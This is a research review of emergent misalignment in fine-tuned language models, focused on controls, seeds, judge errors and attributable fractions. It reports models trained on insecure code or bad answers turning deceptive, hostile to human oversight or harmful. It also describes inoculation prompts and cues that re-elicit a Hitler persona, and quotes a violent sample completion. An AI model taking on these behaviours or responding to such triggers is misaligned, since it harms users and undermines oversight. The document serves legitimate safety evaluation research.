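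Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On the same eight questions, 7.5% of the insecure model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure model's, which gives an attributable fraction of 97%. They drew about 800 answers from each model, so the secure model's 0.2% is only one or two answers. The effect varied widely by question. On a 100-point alignment scale, the insecure model scored 32 points lower than the secure one when asked for a wish, and 30 points lower when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The gap was only 2 or 3 points when the user was bored or had had enough of her husband. It averaged 11.7 points over the eight questions and 6.5 over the 48 preregistered ones.

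### How much the secure control changes the answer

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four large models on Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets. They asked each model the eight selected questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100:

| Model | Untouched | Secure | Insecure | Drop from untouched | Drop from secure |
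|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 32.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 35.3 | 30.0 |

The choice of control hardly matters for the two OpenAI models. For Qwen3-235B, about a third of the drop also occurred after training on secure code, so comparing the insecure-code model with the untouched model would overstate the effect of the security flaws.

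These are shares of a change in an average score, so they depend on how researchers express the score. Costa and Vicente also had the models play a hundred characters and measured how consistently each character answered the same question. They defined consistency as the reciprocal of the spread of repeated answers. Consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure training and by 60% after secure training. By this measure, the insecure code accounts for a fifth of the loss. The same results mean that the spread roughly quadrupled after insecure training and grew to about 2.5 times its original size after secure training, so the insecure code accounts for about half of the increase in spread. Counting harmful answers avoids this problem, though the count still depends on the judge's cutoff.

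A matched control can also increase the attributable fraction. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. The untouched model got 24.5% of the questions wrong, the secure model 17.0% and the insecure model 36.5%. The fraction of the insecure model's wrong answers attributable to its training is 33% against the untouched model and 53% against the secure one. The second figure is higher because training on secure code made GPT-4o more truthful. A company deciding whether to fine-tune at all needs the 33%, while one that will fine-tune on code anyway and is deciding whether to remove the flaws first needs the 53%.

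The choice of control can even affect which models seem most vulnerable. Across their models, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the better aligned a model was at the start, the more its alignment fell when it was trained on insecure code (correlation −0.60). But starting alignment did not predict the difference in alignment between the versions trained on insecure and secure code (−0.15, indistinguishable from zero). Well-aligned models may therefore lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, without being especially sensitive to insecure code.

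### Harmless training can be harmful

The secure control is necessary because fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on two popular collections of ordinary questions and answers, with any about safety removed. When given 440 unsafe requests, every fine-tuned model complied substantially more often than its original.

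They also tested whether the training process or the new answers caused the increase in compliance with unsafe requests. They had one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, answer the training questions, and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its compliance ended only slightly above the original level. This control keeps the questions and the mechanics of training the same, so most of the increase must have come from the content or format of the human-written answers.

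*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on only 100 harmless examples complied with more than 52% of harmful requests, even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with safety training. *DataShield* (2026) looked at the internal activity of models after such training and found that they still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but had become more inclined to comply with the harmful ones.

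Fine-tuning on harmless data can either raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on each of four harmless tasks and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. The rate of harmful answers rose in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task and fell in 5. Training on school mathematics lowered it from 27% to 8% in a small Qwen model, while training on yes-or-no reading questions raised it from 9% to 17% in a small Llama model. The two largest increases were probably judging errors. Two Qwen models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter also answered unsafe prompts with one letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

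So testers have to train the control themselves, from the same starting model and with the same settings, rather than subtract a standard correction for the effect of fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues add that if two datasets differ in size, the model trained on the larger one also takes more training steps, so the comparison mixes the effect of the content with the effect of longer training.

The baseline must also measure the same behavior. Most of these studies of harmless training count how often a model complies with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment involves bad answers to innocent questions, and the rate of one can change without the other. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, training on insecure code lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests only from 99.0% to 98.1%. But DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, gave misaligned completions to 22% of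 their ordinary prompts after training on secure code. A tester who assumed a baseline near zero for that model would attribute far too much misalignment to the insecure code.

### Twelve open models with two seeds

In their main experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein used twelve open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using 5,400 examples, and repeated nearly all the training with a second seed. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power seeking, instead of the original eight questions. One was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, and the insecure-code version wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

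Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10, with 10 as fully aligned. The effect of the insecure code is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's. Schreiber and Goldstein called it consistent if it was statistically significant with both seeds, which was true of only 2 of the 12 models. Three others reached significance with one seed:

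| Model | First seed | Second seed | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |

In six of the other seven models, the difference was always less than half a point. In the seventh, GPT-OSS-20B, the insecure version scored better with both seeds, but not significantly.

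These results are good evidence that emergent misalignment from insecure code is weak or absent in many models. But "2 of 12" counts significant tests, so it probably understates how many models the insecure code affected. Llama-3.1-70B was left out because its first result had a p-value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 cutoff. Of the 11 models with two seeds, 8 had a positive difference with both seeds. If the choice of dataset made no difference, we would expect that in about a quarter of them, or three.

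The two consistent models were also among the largest. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, larger models tended to show a larger effect. This correlation depends on a few very large models, so it could reflect something else about how their developers trained them.

The length of training also mattered. After 8 of about 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. Its harmful behavior did not yet differ significantly from that of its secure control, though a small difference could have gone undetected. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the gap between the insecure and secure versions. Removing the flaws from the code would by definition remove the whole gap, so most of the gap depended on both the flaws and the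 default learning rate.

### Why one training run is one observation

Thousands of responses from one training run can establish that the resulting model is misaligned. But the claim that a dataset makes models misaligned covers every model that the same training setup could have produced, so each run counts as one observation for that claim.

Fraser and colleagues trained five models with different seeds for each recipe. For the recipe with the widest spread, the models' compliance with unsafe requests ranged from 73% to 82%. Sampling error alone would typically have produced a range of about 5 points, so some of the 9-point spread probably came from differences between the training runs. A researcher who trained only one model with each of two recipes could easily mistake a gap like this for an effect of the data.

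A two-level model separates these sources of variation. Suppose that testers train J pairs of models, each with one insecure and one secure version, and give them all the same I prompts. Let d be the difference between the two versions' rates of misaligned answers on prompt i in pair j:

$$d_{ij} = \Delta + u_j + v_i + e_{ij}$$

Here Δ is the average effect of the insecure code, which the testers want to know. The term u is the amount by which a particular pair departs from this average because of its seeds, and v is the amount by which a particular prompt does. The last term, e, covers everything else, including luck in the responses. The average of all the differences estimates Δ with a variance of

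$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJ}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding term. More responses to each prompt reduce only part of σₑ. More prompts reduce the last two terms. Only more runs reduce the first one. If the effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a single pair leaves an uncertainty of about ±4 points, even with unlimited prompts and responses. With five pairs, it shrinks to less than ±2. And with a single pair the testers cannot even estimate σᵤ, so they have no way of knowing how large this uncertainty is.

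An interval from one run therefore leaves this term out. Costa and Vicente acknowledge this for the part of their study with one run per dataset, where their intervals treat the trained models as fixed. Schreiber and Goldstein's p-values have the same limitation, because each compares 720 completions from one insecure model with 720 from one secure model. A very small p-value shows that these two models differ, but the seeds could still be the reason. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the two seeds gave opposite results on which version was better aligned, and the second seed's result, which favored the insecure version, was significant (p = 0.038).

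Two seeds are much better than one because they can reveal a disagreement, but they give a very poor estimate of the variation between runs. If we treat each seed's difference as a single observation, the 95% interval is −4.9 to 12.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and −0.1 to 2.3 points for Qwen3-235B. Both intervals include zero, even though these are the two models with a consistent effect.

Pooling data across models narrows the intervals. If we assume that the choice of seed matters about equally for all 11 models with two seeds, the disagreements between the pairs of results give a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for a single difference. The intervals are then 2.9–4.6 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.3–1.9 for Qwen3-235B, and both exclude zero. The assumption is doubtful, since some models' scores were much noisier than others'. But researchers with only two runs per model need information from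 elsewhere, and similar experiments on other models are a reasonable source.

### Three seeds and a reversed control

Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized open model, on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and on the teaching version, with three seeds each. The 400 responses from each fine-tuned model, and 400 from the untouched one, answered the eight selected questions. None of the untouched model's responses was misaligned. At the end of training the rates were:

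| Seed | Insecure | Teaching | Fraction against untouched | Fraction against teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25% | 6.00% | 100% | −14% |
| 1 | 4.25% | 8.00% | 100% | −88% |
| 2 | 2.25% | 7.75% | 100% | −244% |
| Average | 3.92% | 7.25% | 100% | −85% |

If the control is the model without fine-tuning, all of the same misaligned answers are attributable to the training on insecure code. That control gave no misaligned answers, and allowing for sampling error, the fraction is still probably above 80%. If the control is the teaching version, the fraction is negative, because the model that learned to insert flaws into code without warning gave fewer misaligned answers than the one that supplied them on request. The second comparison therefore gives no support for the idea that deceiving the user corrupted this model, as it seems to have done with GPT-4o, though someone who knew only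 the first comparison might conclude that it had.

We also can't conclude that the teaching version is worse, because with only three runs, whether the difference is significant depends on choices as small as whether we pair the runs by seed. The teaching version's rate is 3.3 points higher. If we pool the three seeds and treat all 1,200 responses per dataset as independent, the interval for that difference is 1.5 to 5.2 points. If we instead treat the difference for each seed as one observation, the interval is −2.6 to 9.3, which includes zero. If we treat the runs as separate observations but don't pair them by seed, it is 0.2 to 6.5, which excludes zero.

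More seeds would not solve the whole problem, because there are only eight questions. No model gave a misaligned answer to three of them, and one question dominated the results for every fine-tuned model. Nadaf's interval for the first insecure model, which allows for variation between questions, runs from 0% to 15%. In the two-level model, the term for prompts is therefore larger here than the term for runs, at least for the rate of a single model. Part of the prompt term cancels when two models answer the same questions, but a comparison that depends so heavily on one question is weak evidence about misalignment in general.

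For this reason Nadaf relied mainly on a more sensitive measure. For each of 75 prompts, he prepared misaligned and aligned answers and measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probability the model assigned to the misaligned ones. By the end of training, this measure had shifted toward the misaligned answers by an average of 39.5 units with the insecure code and 35.0 with the teaching version. On this measure, the insecure code had the larger effect, as in the GPT-4o experiment. But the teaching version produced most of the shift too, so 4.5 of the 39.5 units, or 11%, are due to giving flawed code to users who had not asked for it.

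## The EMERGE benchmark: unequal baseline rates and errors by the judge

Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers without fine-tuning, so the baseline hardly affected his calculations. For other behaviors, the baseline can be larger than the effect of fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues' EMERGE benchmark for emergent misalignment measures eight behaviors separately. One is deception, which the models showed in 40% to 70% of their answers before fine-tuning. When baselines differ this much, two measures can rank the same effects in opposite orders.

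### Eight behaviors and their baselines

EMERGE has 3,202 prompts, about 400 for each behavior. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets to get 104 models, and drew ten responses to each prompt. They left out prompts on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad legal advice was asked no legal questions. Two judge models scored every response for the specific behavior rather than for general misalignment.

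On the EMERGE scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means every answer shows the behavior. A negative score means the behavior became rarer.

| Behavior | Baseline rate across the eight models | Score after training on bad answers | Score of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 40% to 70% | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 18% to 46% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 6% to 48% | 0.13 | 0.00 |
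| Discrimination | 2% to 17% | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Dangerous content | 0.2% to 10% | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 2% to 9% | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Abusive content | 0.2% to 5% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0% to 0.6% | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The deception prompts pressure a model to deny something it has been told is true, which partly explains the high baseline. Gupta and colleagues object that such tests don't clearly distinguish deceiving someone from following an instruction to play a role.

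The controls, which were trained on good answers, scored −0.02 on average, compared with 0.23 for the models trained on bad answers, so the bad content accounts for nearly all of the change. The one large exception was Ministral-3-14B, which scored 0.28 after training on secure code. Secure code was the only control that did not reuse the harmful dataset's prompts. Some of the apparent effect of insecure code on Ministral-3-14B may come from training on code of any kind.

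The models' scores differed widely. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average, 0.57, but it also lost about 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have affected this model less because of its unusual architecture, since the method changed the attention component in only 16 of 64 layers. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so the differences between models also partly reflect chance in training.

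A tester who used only the eight questions that most researchers use would have missed some of these effects. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to those questions on average, but they scored 0.18 for discrimination. Models fine-tuned on wrong mathematics scored zero on the eight questions and 0.31 for deception.

### Dividing by the room left for harm

Domingues and colleagues chose their score because a behavior that starts at 70% can rise by at most 30 points. They divide the increase by the room that was left:

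$$\text{EMERGE score} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

The attributable fraction has the same numerator as the EMERGE score but divides it by p1. Under monotonicity, the numerator is the share of cases that are harmful only because of the fine-tuning. The EMERGE score divides this by the share of cases that would have been harmless without the fine-tuning. The result is the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that fine-tuning turns a harmless answer into a harmful one.

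If the fine-tuning also prevents some harmful answers, the score is a lower bound on that chance. The upper bound is p1/(1 − p0), capped at 100%.

The two measures can diverge sharply even when the increase is the same:

| Rates | Difference | Attributable fraction | EMERGE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 20 points | 67% | 22% |
| 60% to 80% | 20 points | 25% | 50% |

The difference measures the extra harm to users, which is 20 more harmful answers per hundred prompts in both rows. The attributable fraction is for someone who has already received a harmful answer and wants to know whether to blame the fine-tuning. The EMERGE score is the right measure for a developer who wants to know how much of the original model's good behavior the fine-tuning destroyed. In the first row, harmless answers fall from 90% to 70% of all answers, so 22% of them are lost. In the second, they fall from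 40% to 20%, so half are lost.

The same reversal occurs in EMERGE's results. Averaged over the eight models, deception rose by about 21 points from a baseline of 54%, and help with weapons rose by about 5 points from a baseline of 6%. The score for deception is ten times as high, but the attributable fraction calculated from these averages is 28% for deception and 44% for help with weapons. Fine-tuning increased deception by more points, but a deceptive answer is less likely to be due to fine-tuning than an answer that helps with weapons is.

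Insecticide researchers have used the same formula since 1925, when the entomologist W. S. Abbott published it to correct for insects that would have died without the poison. Suppose that a poison kills half of the insects that would otherwise survive. If 10% die naturally, 55% of the treated insects will die, and if 60% die naturally, 80% will. Abbott's formula gives 50% in both cases, while the attributable fraction falls from 82% to 25%.

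Abbott's formula makes trials comparable if the cause acts with the same probability on every case that would not otherwise have shown the effect, which is a reasonable assumption for a poison. Fine-tuning might instead multiply each baseline rate by the same factor, in which case the attributable fraction would stay constant and the EMERGE score would rise with the baseline. The eight behaviors fit neither pattern, since both measures vary widely among them. A higher EMERGE score for deception than for abuse is therefore not good evidence that fine-tuning has a stronger tendency to cause deception.

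The score is also awkward when the rate of harmful behavior falls. A fall from 60% to 40% gives −0.5, but a fall from 10% to zero gives only −0.11, even though it removes the behavior. The preventable fraction, (p0 − p1)/p0, is easier to interpret in these cases. It is 33% for the first fall and 100% for the second.

Negative scores matter when the control replaces the original model as the baseline. For deception, Domingues and colleagues subtract the controls' −0.114 from 0.429 and report a gap of 0.543. This gap is not itself a probability of sufficiency. A model that scores S has kept a share 1 − S of the original model's harmless answers, so the score measured directly against the control is

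$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.429}{1 + 0.114} \approx 0.49$$

By this estimate, bad training answers made about half of the answers deceptive that would have been honest after good training.

### How judge errors change the fraction

All of these rates come from judges, which make two kinds of mistake. The judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags. Its *false positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the judge reports

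$$q = s\,p + f(1 - p) = f + (s - f)\,p$$

Suppose s is 90% and f is 2%, and fine-tuning raises the true rate from 1% to 5%. The true attributable fraction is 80%. Out of 1,000 responses from the fine-tuned model, the judge flags 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 19 of the 950 harmless ones, for a total of 64. Out of 1,000 responses from the original model, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 20 of the 990 harmless ones, for a total of 29. The apparent fraction is (64 − 29)/64, or 55%.

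Most of the baseline now consists of the judge's false positives. They almost cancel in the difference between the two rates, which is 3.5 points instead of 4, but they remain in the denominator of the fraction. Missed cases distort the fraction much less. If the judge had no false positives but caught only half of each model's harmful responses, both rates would halve and the fraction would still be 80%.

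The EMERGE score has the opposite weakness. The same judge distorts the two measures as follows:

| True rates | True attributable fraction | Apparent fraction | True EMERGE score | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 80% | 55% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 10% to 30% | 67% | 62% | 22% | 20% |
| 60% to 80% | 25% | 24% | 50% | 39% |

False positives distort the attributable fraction most when the behavior is rare, so a test of rare misalignment needs a judge that seldom flags harmless answers. When the behavior is common, as in EMERGE's deception test, the harmful responses that the judge misses inflate the count of harmless ones, which lowers the EMERGE score. That test therefore needs a judge that seldom misses deceptive answers.

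In these examples the judge makes errors at the same rate for both models, so its errors can make a real effect look smaller but can't make one appear where none exists. Suppose instead that fine-tuning has no effect on harm, and 1% of both models' responses are harmful. The fine-tuned model writes in an odd style, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its harmless responses but only 2% of the original model's. The apparent rates of harm are then 5.9% and 2.9%. The apparent attributable fraction is 51%, just above the 50% that corresponds to the courts' test of a doubled risk.

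### Harmless training that looked misaligned

In a student project at Georgia Tech, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ordinary datasets, including medical questions, personal finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. They asked each fine-tuned model the 48 preregistered questions from Betley and colleagues, 15 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers using the original judge prompt. Several of the models appeared to have become misaligned.

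When the researchers read the flagged answers, they found many that should not have been flagged. The model trained on fiction had answered serious questions with stories. Models trained to produce structured output had replied with database queries. The finance model had given medical advice that was merely poor. The original judge prompt had a label for irrelevant Python code, because Betley and colleagues had noticed that models trained on code sometimes produced it. It had no such label for stories or database queries, so the judge's errors depended on what a model had been trained on.

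Hao and Andrews then described the training data to the judge in a new prompt and told it to count only broad misalignment. All the rates fell. They concluded that the finance and fiction datasets had caused only "trace amounts" of emergent misalignment, on certain types of question.

The new prompt describes how the model was trained, so the judge may accept answers that it would otherwise flag. The prompt also differs for each dataset, which makes the results harder to compare. Hao and Andrews checked samples of the new judgments by hand but did not estimate how often the judge was wrong.

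Some of the discounted answers were dangerous. The customer support model assured a user that it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. Hao and Andrews attribute this to ignorance, which is a good reason to exclude it from a study of whether a model has taken on a malicious character. A company that wants to know how much harm its fine-tuning causes should count it, since the user would be just as badly hurt. The first judge was right that the answer was harmful, and the disagreement is about whether to count harm that comes from ignorance.

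In a comment on the post, Jan Betley distinguished whether a model shows any emergent misalignment from how much it shows. Reading the flagged answers is enough to settle the first question. A claim that one model is more misaligned than another also requires evidence that it does not just give more answers of the kind the judge mislabels. A matched control helps because a model trained on harmless fiction in the same style would probably produce similar false positives.

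### One set of responses, several fractions

The choice of judge can change the attributable fraction even when the model's style stays the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, three judges scored the same set of about 400 responses. GPT-4o flagged 9.85% as misaligned, an open model from OpenAI flagged 5.75%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.5%. A judge that misses most harmful responses but has no false positives leaves the fraction unchanged, so the judge with the lowest rate is not necessarily the worst one for estimating it. But 0.5% is only two responses, which is far too few for a useful interval.

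How scores exactly at the cutoff are counted also matters, because judges tend to give round numbers. Gupta and colleagues rescored a model that another team had fine-tuned on legal data. Its misalignment rate was 27% if a score of 30 counted as aligned and 42% if it counted as misaligned. They recommend averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probability. These averages rarely equal exactly 30, and the rate was 32.7% under either rule.

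They also advise researchers to treat such rates as relative measures. Yet relative measures can move too, even when the same judge scores both models under the same rule. Besides their model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, Gupta and colleagues trained one on harmless answers about manure and similar subjects. If we treat the second as a control for the first, purely as an illustration, their figures give the following fractions:

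| Judge and rule | Aesthetic model | Manure model | Apparent fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, cutoff scores excluded | 3.7% | 3.2% | 15% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.9% | 4.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini, cutoff scores included | 9.6% | 6.8% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, cutoff scores excluded | 8.0% | 5.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, cutoff scores included | 12.9% | 7.2% | 44% |

The responses are identical in every row. Using one judge and one rule for both models prevents the worst errors, but the fraction still ranges from 15% to 44%.

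EMERGE's ranking of models is more robust. Domingues and colleagues recalculated it with 15 combinations of cutoffs for alignment and coherence, and the only changes were swaps between adjacent models among the four closely matched ones in the middle. Both judges also ranked all eight models in the same order, but they can make the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.80 with each other but averaged only about 0.6 with a human who labeled a sample of responses.

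### Correcting the rates

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example with rates of 6.4% and 2.9%, it recovers the true 5% and 1%. When both models share the same error rates, the corrected attributable fraction is simpler still:

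$$AF = \frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1 - f}$$

The judge's sensitivity cancels out, so testers need to know only the rate f at which it flags harmless responses, but they need to know it precisely. Suppose the judge flagged 4 of 200 responses that people had labeled harmless. The estimate of f is 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 5%. If f is 0.8%, the attributable fraction is 63%. If f is 2.9%, the same as the observed baseline, the fraction is 100%, and any higher f would make the true baseline negative. The fraction could therefore be anything from 63% to 100%. If the judge flagged 40 of 2,000 such responses, the range would narrow to between 71% and 95%. These ranges do not include the sampling error in the two observed rates.

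Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines the sources of error. With n judged responses, m₀ human-labeled harmless responses and m₁ human-labeled harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

The factor in front makes the correction unstable when the judge is poor. If s − f is 0.5, every standard error doubles. When harm is rare, p² is tiny, so errors in s hardly matter and most of the human labels should go to harmless responses. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

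A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, corrects the judge's rate without estimating s and f. Testers have people label a random sample of the responses, measure how much higher the judge's rate is than the people's on that sample, and subtract the difference from the judge's rate on all the responses. If the judge flags 6.4% of all responses, and flags 32 in a sample of 500 where people find 25 harmful, the correction is 7/500, or 1.4 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 5%. A tuned version gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative, and uses only the human labels when the judge's are useless.

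Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these standard errors for the fine-tuned model in the example, with 10,000 responses that only the judge has scored and 400 random ones that people have labeled too:

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
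|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.4% | 0.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 5% | 1.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5% | 0.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Tuned version | 5% | 0.7 points |

The uncorrected judge gives the most precise estimate, but it is the only method whose estimate is biased, and its narrow interval would exclude the true rate. The corrected methods improve only modestly on human labels alone, because the 400 labels contain about 20 harmful responses no matter how many more responses the judge scores.

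### Correcting each model separately

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when harmful responses are more common in the tested set than in the labeled one, provided that s and f are the same in both. This is an apparent advantage over prediction-powered inference, which lacks this property. Testers could therefore label responses from one model and reuse the error rates for others, which would save a lot of work.

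But a model's style can change the judge's error rates, as it did with the Qwen3-4B fine-tunes. In the example where fine-tuning caused no harm, applying the original model's false positive rate of 2% to both models would raise the false attributable fraction from 51% to 77%. The correction subtracts 2 points from each model's rate, so the fine-tuned model's extra false positives make up a larger share of what remains. Using each model's own false positive rate reduces the fraction to zero.

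Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data when comparing two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with an s − f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

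Separate corrections avoided the confident error but did not fully solve the problem. The Rogan–Gladen formula gave an interval from −64 to 53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was too large. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor. Grading biology answers may be harder than recognizing harmful ones, but testers have to check whether this is true for their own judge.

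EMERGE's existing labels don't allow this correction. One person labeled 425 responses from an earlier run, spread over eight behaviors, which is far too few to estimate error rates for each of 104 fine-tuned models. Judge error is still an unlikely explanation for the average score of 0.23. The matched controls scored close to zero, so the judges' false positive rate would have to be roughly 25 points higher for the models trained on bad answers than for their controls. The result for help with weapons is much less certain. Both judges agreed only weakly with the human on that behavior (0.30), and a false positive rate about 5 points higher for the fine-tuned models could produce the whole increase.

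## Inoculation prompts and other triggers: separating the trigger from the change of prompt

EMERGE leaves out prompts on the subject of a model's training data, so it can miss harmful behavior that appears only when a prompt resembles that data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński and colleagues looked for such behavior after three treatments meant to prevent emergent misalignment. One mixes good examples into the bad training data, and another trains the model on good examples afterwards. The third, *inoculation prompting*, adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior or makes it seem acceptable. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model.

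The idea is that training on bad answers does less to make a model bad in general if the prompt already explains those answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training example includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later writes English in capitals. The method can work very well in standard tests. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, it lowered emergent misalignment in three small models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a preventable fraction of about 96%.

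### Cues that bring the behavior back

Dubiński and colleagues tested their models on the eight questions that most researchers use, with and without a cue from the training data:

| Training | Cue in the test prompt | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | A request to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
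| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | A request to answer as a Python string | 0.04% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A classroom setting | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Hitler persona, inoculated | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

The first row is for a single question, about being bored, and the others are averages over all eight questions. The fraction attributable to the cue is 90% or more in the first four rows, but the cues are not equally dangerous. The 0.41% in the third row is only about ten answers out of 2,400.

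The fourth row also changes how to interpret Betley and colleagues' teaching control. GPT-4.1 trained on that data looked safe until the questions mentioned a class, while only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned with the same cue.

Some prompts that trigger the behavior are hard to guess. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In the persona models, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make the model adopt the Hitler persona again. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt triggers the behavior more strongly when the model's internal activity under that prompt is closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the strength of the trigger better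 than comparing the text of the prompts alone.

The rate of misaligned answers can also depend on which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained inoculated models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave 21.6% misaligned answers after training on a Qwen model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on its own answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 2.1%, but for Qwen3-32B the rate barely changed.

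Training on written-out reasoning also seemed to help. It lowered DeepSeek's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, a preventable fraction of 83%. But training on the same final answers with the reasoning deleted lowered the rate to 6.3%. Compared with that matched control, the reasoning prevented 51%.

### The trigger's share of harmful answers

The persona models in the last row were trained on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With this prompt, 13% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 6% with no system prompt. The attributable fraction is (13 − 6)/13, or 54%.

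The share of all misaligned answers due to the trigger depends on how often users or developers include it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts contain it. Those 100 produce 13 misaligned answers and the other 9,900 produce 594, for a total of 607. Without the trigger there would have been 600, so the population attributable fraction is 7/607, and blocking the trigger would prevent only about 1% of the misaligned answers. If a developer put the same sentence in an app's system prompt, however, all of that app's traffic would contain it and the share would be 54%.

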